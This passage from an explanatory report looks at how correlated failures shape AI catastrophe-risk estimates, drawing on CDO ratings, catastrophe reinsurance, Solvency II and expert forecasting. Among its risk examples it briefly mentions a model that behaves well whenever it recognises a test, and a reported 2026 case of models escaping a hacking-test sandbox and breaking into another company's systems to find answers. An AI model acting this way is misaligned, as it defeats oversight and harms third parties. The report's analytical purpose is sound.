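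Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found a similar pattern inside one agency. The department that issued ratings made more favourable assumptions than the department that later monitored the same CDOs and had different financial incentives. CDOs given the more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded.

Issuers could also shop around for the most generous agency. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that securities rated by only one agency were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. But more than 80% of the securities they studied had two or three ratings, so they think shopping explains only part of the collapse. They also blame models that failed to account for defaults caused by the wider economy. On average, about 70% of the assets in the mortgage CDOs they examined were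 housing securities, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs concentrated in housing.

Incentives probably do more to explain why nobody corrected the mistakes than how they began. When Standard & Poor's chose a correlation of 0.3, these CDOs held a much wider mix of assets, and the figure looked strict. Shrinking the AAA tranches by 12% also would not have saved a CDO whose assets had all failed.

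The estimates of default probability and correlation were too low largely because both came from a period in which house prices had not fallen nationwide. Averaging over only good years makes defaults look unlikely and unrelated. AI experts who consider only the most likely world make the same two errors. Splitting the rating between two groups then did the most harm, because it treated the remaining common risk as if further pooling could remove it.

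### Modellers who distrusted the formula

MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight modellers before the crisis, and five of them commented on the quality of the Gaussian copula. Four criticized it, including some who had helped develop it. The fifth defended it as flexible and fast to compute but admitted that it underestimated extreme events.

The most common complaint about the standard model was that no single correlation fitted all the tranches of a CDO. The model treats correlation as a property of the pool, so one figure should reproduce the market price of every tranche. In practice, the safest tranche always needed a higher correlation than the middle ones. Modellers called this the correlation skew and used a different correlation for each tranche, which matched the prices but contradicted the model's assumption about the pool.

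Sometimes even that failed, and no correlation could reproduce the prices of some tranches. This happened on some days after Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford in May 2005, and much more often in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Modellers responded by assuming that investors recover less after a default when the economy is bad, and kept using the formula.

They kept the model because bonuses, risk control and trading between banks depended on it. A typical deal lasted five to ten years, but traders wanted the expected profit to count toward their bonus in the first year. Accountants had to accept the valuation first, and they were most willing to accept one from the model everyone else used. Risk controllers used the same model to check whether traders had covered their risks. Traders at different banks also negotiated complex deals by quoting the model's correlations to each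 other. The J.P. Morgan team that developed the standard version did not use it for the bank's own valuations until a year later, when everyone else already did.

Rating agencies still assumed low correlations after the crisis. In *Debt correlations in the wake of the financial crisis*, Nickerson and Griffin (2017) studied CDOs backed by corporate loans and estimated a default correlation of 0.12. The agencies had assumed 0.01 before the crisis and raised this to 0.03 afterwards.

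Assuming independence between AI pathways could become standard in the same way. The assumption makes the combined probability easy to calculate and reproduce, and forecasters who use it don't have to defend a correlation estimate.

### From tranches to AI pathways

The pathways and safeguards in a model of AI risk correspond to the bonds in a pool, and the question an estimator asks determines which tranche is the right comparison.

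| Tranche | It fails if | AI counterpart | Effect of higher correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Any bond defaults | At least one pathway leads to catastrophe | Less likely |
| Senior | Every bond defaults | All the safeguards on a pathway fail | More likely |

Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time have the same arithmetic as the three-bond pool. The effect of correlation on the total follows the sign rule from the discussion of bounds, which assumes that the marginal probabilities stay fixed.

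In a full model of AI risk they do not stay fixed, because the safeguards help to determine the marginals. Suppose there are two pathways, each with two safeguards that fail 10% of the time, and that a pathway leads to catastrophe whenever both of its safeguards fail. The total is then:

| | Pathways independent | Pathways always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on a pathway independent | 2% | 1% |
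| Safeguards on a pathway always fail together | 19% | 10% |

Dependence between the pathways roughly halves the total, while dependence between the safeguards multiplies it by about ten. An estimator who allows for correlation only when combining the pathways would lower her total from 2% to 1%. If the safeguards also share weaknesses, the correct total is 10%. The CDO-squared had a similar structure, and correlation at the lower level likewise caused most of the error in the ratings.

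Estimators can also count the benefit of diversification twice. Suppose a developer's three safeguards all fail together 1.07% of the time, as in the beta-factor example, and a common cause accounts for 1 percentage point of this. A government adds three safeguards with the same figures. Multiplying the two 1.07% probabilities gives a 0.011% chance that all six fail. But the developer's safeguards have already removed most of the risk from separate failures, so the remaining risk comes mainly from the common cause. If that cause is, say, a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, it may defeat the government's safeguards too. In that case, the chance that all six fail is about 1%, nearly 90 times higher.

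Wrongly assuming independence does less harm when combining pathways than when estimating each one. If an estimator underestimates each pathway because she overlooks weaknesses its safeguards share, then treating the pathways as independent usually raises the total and offsets a little of the first error.

### Where the analogy breaks

CDO modellers could use prices and default records to estimate correlation. For corporate CDOs, they could use the correlation between companies' share prices as a rough substitute for the correlation their models needed. From 2003 and 2004, they could also infer the correlation implied by the prices of standardised tranches. Neither kind of data exists for AI risk, because nobody trades claims on whether AI safeguards will fail together and there is no record of AI catastrophes.

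The difference is smaller for the mortgage CDOs that caused most of the trouble. Their modellers had few defaults to study and drew the wrong conclusions from the data they had. No standardised tranches of mortgage securities traded until February 2007, and even the prices of corporate tranches depended on more than beliefs about correlation. One modeller told MacKenzie and Spears that the formula might justify paying investors 0.03% a year on the safest tranche, but that investors would not bother to read the contract for less than 0.10%. For AI, the lack of any catastrophe so far is similarly weak evidence about dependence, because it may only mean that no shared cause has yet reached a dangerous state.

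A CDO also contains a hundred or more similar assets, so the risks specific to each asset nearly average out and most of the remaining risk is shared. AI risk has a handful of very different pathways, so using one correlation for every pair is even less plausible than it was for mortgage securities. But there are few enough pathways that an estimator can examine why each pair is linked, which nobody could do for every pair of mortgages.

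## How catastrophe reinsurers handle losses that arrive together

A reinsurer sells insurance to insurers. A company that covers 100,000 homes can predict its losses from kitchen fires fairly well, but one hurricane could damage half of those homes in a night, so the company pays a reinsurer to cover part of that loss. Insurers call many losses from one event or shared weakness an accumulation. Like the agencies that rated CDOs, reinsurers need to know how likely many things are to fail together, and for natural disasters they mostly estimate this by simulating the disasters.

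### Simulating the storm

A catastrophe model for hurricanes has four steps:

1. Generate many thousands of possible storms, each with a track, a strength and an annual probability.
2. Calculate the wind speed that each storm would bring to every insured building.
3. Estimate the damage to each building from the wind speed and the type of construction.
4. Apply the terms of each policy, such as its deductible and limit, and add up the insurer's losses.

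The output is a probability and a total loss for every storm. In a small hypothetical example, an insurer covers two towns and at most one storm strikes in any year.

| Storm | Chance per year | Loss in northern town | Loss in southern town | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 4% | $60 million | 0 | $60 million |
| Southern | 4% | 0 | $60 million | $60 million |
| Large | 1% | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |

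Each town has a 1% chance of losing $100 million in a given year. The insurer has a 1% chance of losing $200 million, because the same storm causes both losses. If the towns' losses were independent, the insurer's 1-in-100-year loss would be only $100 million. The list of storms implies a correlation of 0.38 between the two towns' losses, so nobody had to supply that figure separately.

The correlation also changes when physical conditions change. Suppose the northern town builds a sea wall that stops the northern storm but not the large one. Its average annual loss falls from $3.4 million to $1 million, and the correlation rises to 0.64, because the only storm that can still damage the town also hits its neighbour. An analyst who had estimated 0.38 from old claims would miss this rise. The developer's three safeguards in the discussion of CDOs also raised the correlation of the risk that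 remained.

A catastrophe model is in effect a shared-cause model with thousands of states. Two similar houses in the same wind can still suffer different damage, so the modeller also has to assume how closely those differences are related within each state.

### Why claims records were not enough

Simulation models were on sale by the late 1980s, but few insurers relied on them until Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992. Andrew caused roughly $15 billion of insured losses, and several insurers failed. Many insurers had estimated their worst case from past claims, even though Florida had seen few severe hurricanes in the preceding decades and the number of buildings on its coast had grown greatly. The CDO analysts later made a similar mistake with house prices.

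A longer record would have helped less than one might expect. *The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) examines losses with fat tails, where the probability of exceeding a large loss x falls only as fast as kx^(−α). If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and the average of past losses settles down more slowly than it would for car accidents, if at all. American flood insurance claims from 1980 to 2006 seem to behave this way, even after adjusting for income growth in each county. Adding up the claims of 50 randomly chosen counties did not noticeably thin the tail.

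Modeling a hazard separately from the people and property exposed to it can make the problem easier. Kousky and Cooke found that deaths from natural disasters per US county had a very fat tail between 1995 and 2007, but deaths per resident did not. The highest death tolls came from disasters that hit crowded places, and modelers can look up where people live before a disaster happens.

### Losses outside the model

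A catastrophe model covers only the damage its designers thought to include. Besides wind and rain, Hurricane Katrina in 2005 brought broken levees, toxic spills, fires that nobody could put out, and higher rebuilding costs because so many people needed builders at once. Kousky and Cooke list claims on cargo, cars, floating casinos, workers' compensation, and health and life insurance, several of which earlier catastrophes had barely affected. A model of wind damage to houses could have predicted the damage to every house correctly and still missed many of these losses.

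Two kinds of loss can look unrelated until an extreme event, as with wind and flood damage in Florida. A river can flood on a calm day, and a windy storm can bring little rain, but a severe hurricane causes both kinds of damage. Kousky and Cooke found that the highest flood claims and the highest wind claims in Florida between 2002 and 2006 tended to fall in the same counties and months. Different insurers paid the wind and flood claims, so neither insurer's records alone would have shown the pattern.

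The attacks of 11 September 2001 also caused simultaneous claims in lines of insurance that had even less in common: aircraft, buildings, interrupted business, workers' compensation and life insurance. An insurer that had spread its business across these lines to diversify had in part taken on the same risk several times. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* puts the insured losses at more than $40 billion. Before the attacks, commercial property policies usually covered terrorism without mentioning it or charging for it.

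Insurers spent years in court over whether the two planes that hit the World Trade Center were one event or two, because the policies paid up to a limit for each event. Anyone who builds a list of AI events will face the same question. If a stolen model helps one group carry out an attack in March and another in October, the list could record one theft or two attacks, and that choice will change the estimated dependence between pathways.

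Reinsurers can find some omissions like these by comparing models, but not those the models share. Green (2026), in *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1*, reports that reinsurers test their main catastrophe model against alternatives, which have become easier to use.

### Small correlations in large portfolios

Links too weak to notice can become strong when many losses are added together, as in the copula example of losses in 100 places. Kousky and Cooke give the example of El Niño, a climate pattern that makes fires in Australia and floods in California slightly more likely to happen in the same year. An insurer that modelled the two separately would miss this link.

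Suppose there are two separate groups of N risks, all with the same variance σ², and that any two risks have the same small correlation ρ, whether they are in the same group or not. The covariance between the two totals has N² terms of ρσ² each. The variance of each total has N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation between the totals:

Nρ / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

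With ρ = 0.01, the totals of two groups of 100 risks each have a correlation of 0.50. With 1,000 risks in each group, the correlation rises to 0.91.

Flood claims also show the effect. Kousky and Cooke drew 500 random pairs of US counties and found an average correlation of 0.04, with about 91% of the individual correlations too small to distinguish from zero. The average correlation between total losses was 0.23 for groups of 100 counties and 0.71 for groups of 500. With a pairwise correlation of 0.04, the formula would give 0.81 for groups of 100, not 0.23. This is probably because the formula assumes equal variances, while county losses differ so much in size that a few counties dominate each total. If flood losses have infinite variance, there is also no true correlation for these figures to estimate. The rise from 0.04 to 0.71 is still good evidence that checking pairs is a poor way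 to look for dependence.

These correlations can make insurance unaffordable. In another of Kousky and Cooke's examples, 10,000 homeowners each have a 1% chance of losing $10,000, and the insurer wants at most a 0.5% chance of running out of money. If the losses are independent, it must charge about $126 per policy, a little more than the average loss of $100. If every pair of losses has a correlation of 0.1, it must charge $911. They estimate that a homeowner with $20,000 would pay at most about $200, and so wouldn't buy the policy. Even for a correlation of 0.01, the same method gives $358, which is still too much.

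Even $911 is probably too low, because it assumes that total claims follow a normal distribution. If the yearly risk to all the homes rises and falls together, following a beta distribution (a common choice for an uncertain probability), the same correlation of 0.1 requires about $2,100 per policy. As with copulas, the correlation alone does not determine how large losses are in the worst years.

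The formula also assumes that two risks in different groups are as closely correlated as two risks in the same group. If the correlation between risks is 0.01 within each group but 0.005 across groups, the totals for two groups of 1,000 risks each have a correlation of 0.45, and larger groups never push it above 0.5. Two AI systems from the same developer probably share more weaknesses than two systems from competitors, so incident counts at different companies may be less correlated than the simple formula suggests.

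### Prescribed correlations and prescribed disasters

Most insurers cannot build an event model for every risk they hold, and a regulator could not check thousands of such models. The European Union's Solvency II rules therefore offer a standard formula. Insurers must hold enough capital to keep the chance of insolvency within a year to 0.5%. They calculate a capital charge for each type of risk, roughly the loss they would exceed one year in 200, and combine the charges with correlations that the rules prescribe:

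total charge = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ × Cᵢ × Cⱼ),

where Cᵢ is the charge for risk i and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between risks i and j. Two charges of 100 with a correlation of 0.25 combine to

√(100² + 100² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 100) = 158.

Adding two charges of 100 each would give 200, and assuming independence would give 141. At the top level, the rules use only correlations of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. These round figures are a compromise that every insurer can apply and every supervisor can check, and are plainly not measurements. An insurer that disagrees with them may ask for approval to use its own model.

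The square-root formula is exact if losses follow a joint normal distribution and the charges are measured from the average loss. Catastrophe losses do not follow that distribution. In the example of the two towns, each has a 1-in-100 loss of $100 million. Entering their true correlation of 0.38 into the formula gives a combined figure of $166 million, but the correct figure is $200 million.

Very rare risks can disappear altogether. Suppose an insurer faces two unrelated disasters, each with a 0.4% annual chance of costing $100 million. Each is rarer than one year in 200, so each has a charge of zero, and the formula combines two zeros into zero. But the chance of at least one disaster is 0.8%, so the correct charge for the pair is $100 million. (This applies to any rule that considers only the loss at one fixed probability.)

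AI risk estimators should not borrow this formula for probabilities. Applying it to the running example's three marginals with correlations of zero gives 12.3%, instead of the 18.8% total under independence. The formula combines amounts of money at a fixed probability, whereas a total probability of catastrophe requires combining probabilities of passing a fixed level of harm.

Lloyd's of London can measure its exposure to a shared disaster without estimating correlations. Lloyd's is a market in which many separate syndicates sell insurance, and each could be sensibly cautious while all of them together were badly exposed to the same city. Since the 1990s, Lloyd's has therefore required syndicates to report what they would lose in prescribed disasters, such as a hurricane hitting Miami or a major earthquake in California. Because every syndicate works from the same disaster, Lloyd's can add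 up the reported losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice for terrorism in the United States, where the Federal Insurance Office asks insurers each year to model one particular attack.

A scenario shows how bad a described event would be, but not how likely it is. An insurer can also prepare for the prescribed disasters and neglect others. Prescribed scenarios are still useful where nobody has the data to estimate a frequency, as is the case with AI.

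### One flaw and thousands of claims

Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on models from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has warned that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses", as quoted in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

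Losses that arrive together worry catastrophe reinsurers more than the average loss would suggest. For example, a hypothetical insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim for its own separate AI failure. The insurer pays an average of $100 million a year, and one year in 100 it pays about $180 million or more. If there is also a 2% annual chance that a flaw in a widely used model brings claims from 200 of the companies at once, the average rises to only $140 million. The 1-in-100-year loss rises to about $2.1 billion, nearly twelve times as much as before.

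Hurricanes cause the same kind of jump, but insurers know much more about them. According to Bolivar in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re emphasises that a hurricane is limited to a particular place and date, while a flaw in a popular model could affect many industries and countries at the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adds that a hurricane's damage scales with something physical that instruments can measure, such as wind speed, and that there is no comparable measure for a worse version of a model.

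Insurers also know little about what they have insured. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum wrote *AI Catastrophe Risk* for CyberCube, a company that sells models of cyber risk. They explain that an outside scan can detect that a company uses Anthropic's Claude but can't easily show what for. The use matters because a flaw that is harmless in a tool for drafting emails could be ruinous in one that approves payments.

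A shared model is only one source of accumulation. Trout and colleagues also describe court rulings that could make thousands of companies liable at once, and unplanned interactions between AI agents. In their most interesting case, which involves no flaw, a developer releases a model that is much better at hacking, and the risk rises even for companies that have never used it. A list of each company's suppliers would therefore not show who is exposed.

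The causes of AI losses also don't fit neatly into existing lines of insurance. Coverage under cyber policies often depends on whether an act was malicious or accidental, and Laux and colleagues think AI blurs that distinction. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their sealed environment and, without any criminal's direction, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to find the answers. A cyber insurer and a professional liability insurer could both receive claims from such an incident, as aviation and life insurers did in 2001.

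Some specialists doubt that the models themselves create an accumulation risk. One of them, Berninger, argues in Actuarial Review, the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, that language models do not affect a thousand organisations at once, although an attacker who could launch 100 attacks a week instead of ten "could start to look like an aggregation". Trout and colleagues themselves mention reasons the risk may be smaller than it appears. Providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, many application developers keep a second provider ready, and companies replace their AI software so often that flaws have little time to spread. A second provider helps most during an outage, which everyone notices, and much less when a model has been giving subtly wrong answers for months.

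### Exclusions and a public backstop

Insurers have mostly responded by limiting what they cover. In January 2026, a standard clause took effect that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, and by April state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. One insurer's wording excludes any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI in a lawsuit. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported that the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

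Insurers that do sell AI cover keep the limits low, usually $25 million to $50 million per customer. Trout and colleagues call exclusions and low limits blunt but effective. For the invented insurer, excluding failures at an AI provider would cut the 1-in-100 loss from $2.1 billion back to $180 million, but its customers would bear the losses from those failures themselves.

Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, and Rosanes reports an estimate that such policies account for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Terrorism cover was in a similar position before September 2001, and insurers could withdraw from AI just as suddenly. Trout and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI disaster does $100 billion of direct damage and the economy loses several trillion, partly because insurers stop offering cover. The insurers' reaction to the first loss would then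 cause further losses, and a list of the disaster's direct victims would not include this link.

After earlier shocks of this kind, governments took on the largest losses. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993 after IRA bombings led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism, and the United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. CSIS prefers the older model used for American nuclear power, in which each operator carries its own insurance, the whole industry pays for a second layer after an accident, and the federal government backs both. An AI version might have about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS would prepare the government layer now but not use it until there is enough loss data to design it properly.

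Private investors could also carry some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* finds that AI bonds have no agreed trigger, since a provider's outage or the withdrawal of a model may be only weakly related to insured losses. Investors once liked catastrophe bonds because hurricanes are unrelated to the stock market, but Kousky and Cooke note that one bond missed an interest payment because Lehman Brothers failed in 2008.

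The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS cites, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", since existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is growing. Some of those raising the alarm also stand to gain from it. The company behind *Underwriting the Agent Economy* insures AI agents, and the sponsor of the CSIS research promotes the independent verifiers that CSIS recommends. The case for accumulation doesn't depend on their figures, though, because it follows from many companies using the same few models. Neither side has much evidence on how often a serious flaw will occur.

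### What an AI risk estimator can use

The most useful practice to borrow from reinsurers is starting from an event and estimating its losses in every line of business. Someone estimating AI risk could likewise start from the theft of a leading model, a war between great powers, or a flaw in a training method that several developers share, and work out how each would affect misuse, misalignment and governance failure. This makes it harder to forget that two pathways depend on the same event.

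Hurricane modelers estimate the frequency of storms from more than a century of weather records and the damage from a great many insurance claims. No comparable record exists for AI events that could lead to a catastrophe, so estimators have to use their own judgment for both the frequency and the effects of each event. The Geneva Association (2025), a research body for the insurance industry, calls simulation a promising direction for AI because loss data are so limited. But if the inputs are guesses, simulating 100,000 futures does not make the results more reliable than those guesses, even if the output looks smooth.

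Nuclear insurance offers a more hopeful precedent. Trout and colleagues write that by the 1970s insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy despite having very little data, probably because they employed engineers and inspected plants. But inspectors knew where the reactors were, and CSIS points out that there were roughly a hundred of them under a single regulator, whereas businesses have built AI into millions of processes. Inspection may work better for the few developers that train the most capable models, and those companies also matter most for misalignment.

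Prescribed scenarios carry over to AI more easily because they need no record of past events. A government could describe one event in detail, such as criminals obtaining the weights of a leading model, and ask the teams responsible for different pathways what would follow. Their answers would at least be about the same event. The mathematics of small correlations also carries over, but it is useful mainly for large numbers of similar things, such as AI deployments or attempted attacks. It adds little for three pathways, because small correlations among so few have little combined effect.

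Exclusions, limits and backstops have no equivalent for the total risk, because they move a loss from one party to another and no other party could take on the loss from human extinction. Insurance could lower the probability of a catastrophe only by making developers more careful, for instance if insurers refused to cover those with poor safeguards. The record of cyber insurance is discouraging. In a study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their customers more secure.

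Reinsurers also keep careful records of exposure, meaning what an event could hit, and they can do this without data on past disasters. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depends on the same few models, cloud companies and data sources. A similar survey of safeguards could record which developers use the same monitoring models, training methods and outside testers. It would show which safeguards an estimator should not treat as independent, though not how often the shared parts fail.

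## Obtaining dependence from experts and forecasts

A list of shared models and suppliers can show which safeguards might fail together, but people still have to estimate the probabilities. Many experts have a considered view of how likely misuse or misalignment is to cause a catastrophe, but few have quantified how the two are related, so their answers about that relationship depend heavily on how they are asked.

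### Three ways to ask

The shortest question to ask experts is "What is the correlation between a misuse catastrophe and a misalignment catastrophe?", but it works badly for yes-or-no events. As explained in the discussion of copulas, an answer of 0.5 could mean any of three things, and an answer of 0.8 would be impossible with marginal probabilities of 4% and 10%.

Asking for a conditional probability is clearer, for example "If misuse has caused a catastrophe, how likely is misalignment to cause one?" Multiplying the answer by the marginal probability for misuse gives the joint probability. But experts can read the question in two ways. Some will consider what a misuse catastrophe would cause in the world they expect, while others will consider what kind of world has misuse catastrophes. The joint probability requires both considerations. In the two-state governance model, misuse has no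 effect on misalignment, yet the correct answer is 19% instead of 10% because the catastrophe is evidence of weak governance. A better wording is "Suppose you learn that misuse caused a catastrophe before 2100, and you learn nothing else. How likely is it that misalignment also caused one?"

The asker can also name states of the world, such as weak and strong governance, and ask for the probability of each pathway in each state. The experts then don't have to think about dependence directly. This method takes more questions and misses any dependence between the pathways that remains within a state.

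### How accurate the answers are

*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews research on asking experts to estimate dependence. In the most useful experiment it covers, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler asked business students about the dependence between pairs of quantities, such as people's height and weight or a share price and a stock index, and compared the answers with real data.

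| What the asker requests | How well it worked |
|---|---|
| A correlation | More accurate and more coherent than the alternatives |
| A rating from 1 (very strong negative relation) to 7 (very strong positive) | Good accuracy and coherence |
| The chance that the taller of two people is also the heavier | Reasonably accurate, rarely incoherent |
| A conditional probability | Fourth of six in accuracy, among the worst for coherence |
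| A joint probability | Least accurate, often implied an impossible correlation |

(An answer is incoherent if no set of probabilities could make it true together with the expert's other answers.)

Other studies had different results. Werner and colleagues cite research which found that even trained statisticians struggle to judge a correlation from a scatterplot. In a study of air pollution in Alabama, 14 experts each answered questions about one of two versions of a model. Asking for correlations worked best for one version, but asking for conditional probabilities worked best on average across both.

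These results are a weak guide for AI catastrophes. The students were judging height and weight, which vary continuously and which they had seen in thousands of people. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and each pathway either leads to one or does not. For AI pathways, conditional probabilities or named states are still the better choice, provided the asker checks the answers. In another study in the review, experts gave much more coherent conditional probabilities when they could see a table of joint probabilities.

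People also tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen and to underestimate the chance that at least one does. An expert who directly estimates the total probability of catastrophe may therefore put it too low, and her probability that all three catastrophes happen may be too high. Either error looks like a belief in strong positive dependence.

Choosing experts for their record on single quantities may not improve estimates of dependence. In a study of how rainfall amount and duration are related, the experts who scored best on single quantities were not the ones who scored best on dependence.

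### Checking the answers for coherence

Suppose an expert gives a 4% probability of catastrophe from misuse and 10% from misalignment, and says that misalignment has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if misuse causes one. The probability of both is then 4% × 30% = 1.2%, and the probability of at least one is 4% + 10% − 1.2% = 12.8%. The interviewer can test these numbers in three ways.

1. **Ask the question in reverse.** Both directions must give the same joint probability, P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B). The chance of a misuse catastrophe given a misalignment catastrophe must therefore be 12%. An expert who answers 30% again has probably mixed up the two directions, a common mistake that psychologists call confusion of the inverse. No answer above 40% is possible, because the joint probability can't exceed 4%.
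2. **Ask about the other case.** The chance of a misalignment catastrophe without a misuse catastrophe must be (10% − 1.2%) / 96%, or about 9.2%. If the expert says 10%, her marginal for misalignment is really 10.8%.
3. **Compare with the named states.** If her answers for weak and strong governance match the two-state model, they imply a conditional probability of 19%, not 30%. Either she has some other link in mind, such as fast capability growth, or one of her answers is wrong.

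When a check fails, the asker should show the expert the conflict and let her decide which answer to change. If software adjusts the numbers instead, the expert may no longer recognise the result as her own view, as Werner and colleagues point out. Telling her the permitted range in advance prevents the conflict but makes the question harder to answer intuitively.

### The parts and the total in the 2022 tournament

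The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast distant and unlikely events, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. As Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report, the organisers asked for the total risk separately instead of calculating it from the parts, so anyone can compare the two. These are the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100:

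| Cause | Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the parts | 8.0% | 0.47% |
| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

The superforecasters' total for catastrophe is a percentage point above the sum of their probabilities for the listed causes, and their total for extinction is more than twice the sum. Dependence between the listed causes cannot explain this, because the sum is the upper bound on their combined probability however they are related.

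One likely reason is that the total includes causes that have no separate row. Another is that the medians for individual causes need not sum to the median total. If three forecasters each assign 3% to a different cause and nothing to the other two, the median for every cause is zero but the median total is 3%. The figures for pathogens also come from a separate survey after the tournament, which not everyone answered. A fairer test would compare the sum of each forecaster's figures with that forecaster's total.

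The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. This correlation between opinions does not show that the catastrophes themselves are related, but it matters when averaging the group's answers. Multiplying the average marginals gives too low a joint probability, as with the pessimistic and optimistic experts in Murray and colleagues' method. The risks are dependent in the averaged forecast even if every forecaster considers them independent, because the average includes the uncertainty about which forecaster is right.

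The wording of a question can change an estimate far more than dependence does. Commenters on the announcement discuss a survey in which the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who knew more about the subject or about probability, but nobody had tested this. Asking for some inputs in odds and others in percentages could therefore make them impossible to compare.

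A follow-up survey added conditional questions. The superforecasters who answered it had earlier given a median probability of 0.225% to extinction caused by AI by 2100. Their median for extinction was 1% given that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The experts' medians were 2% and 6%. If the follow-up question had also been limited to extinction caused by AI, the superforecasters' answers would be consistent only if they gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5% (0.225% / 1%). The experts' limit would be one third. These limits are rough because the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause, but a tournament could easily run this check on each participant.

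Accuracy so far gives little reason to trust either experts or superforecasters more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers, on subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. They remain far apart on AI. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, almost six times the superforecasters'.

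### Asking about slow and rapid progress

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that regularly surveys more than 300 AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In some surveys it describes several futures and asks for a forecast under each, which is the method of named states. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June 2026. In the slow future, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

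| Experts' median forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress was rapid. When no scenario was specified, they expected little change. They therefore treat the speed of progress as a shared cause that raises the chances of crime, repression and mass death together.

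For rapid progress, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. Subtracting the 10% for AI leaves 5% for other causes. For slow progress, the 2% AI risk makes up 30% of the total, so the total is about 6.7%. That also leaves about 5% for other causes. Both calculations are rough because they treat the medians as if one person had given them. The experts apparently attribute nearly all the added danger of rapid progress to AI.

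The 5% is the probability of a non-AI catastrophe without an AI-related one. If the two kinds are independent, the marginal probability of a non-AI catastrophe is 5.6%, and if they often coincide it could be as high as 15%. The panel's forecasters also disagreed about the boundary between the two kinds. Some thought AI was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that one without AI was hard to imagine, while others saw nuclear war and pandemics as large risks in their own right. A forecaster in the group Samotsvety (2024) had similar trouble with a table of separate risks, noting that one row overlapped with the AI row and that it was unclear where wars caused by AI belonged.

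The panel's forecasts do not yet show how the AI pathways depend on each other, because the institute did not ask about misuse and misalignment separately in each future. An estimator who had separate forecasts and a probability for each future could calculate the total probability of catastrophe as in the two-state governance model.

### Six stages and 42 respondents

Many estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of several stages that must all happen. Alex Bates argued in the essay "Dissolving AI Risk" (2022) that people handle their uncertainty about those stages badly. Bates used six stages based on a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, including whether alignment is hard, whether a misaligned system seeks power and whether it gains enough to disempower humanity. In a survey, 42 readers of three online communities interested in AI risk gave a probability for each stage,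 assuming that someone builds the technology.

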